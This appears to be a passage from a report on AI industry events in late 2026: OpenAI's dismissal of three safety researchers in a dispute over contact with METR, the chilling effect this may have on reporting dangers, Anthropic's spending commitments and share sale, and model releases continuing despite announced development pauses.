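Outside checks also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

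The public can't tell who is right, because the messages in question are private. The dismissals may affect other staff the same way whoever is right. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of reporting a danger, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one will falls to 33%. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

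### Money and speed

AI companies asked for slower development while raising money to keep competing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly, which, in such a competitive market, probably means selling better models every few months. When Calvin criticised its computing deals, Amodei replied that they were ordinary business and predated the call for pacing, which may be true, but Anthropic still has to pay for them.

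Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Its new shareholders can sell if they think caution is costing too much. OpenAI avoided that pressure for a time by postponing its own share sale, but its private investors still expect a return.

AI companies kept releasing new models. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* (2026). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. None of the pauses had left a visible gap in the sequence of releases, and customers have so far given up very little. The pauses may still have value, because a pause in training can delay models that the public won't see for months.

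According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. An extension would be a bigger sacrifice than any the company has made so far, especially if its rivals kept going.
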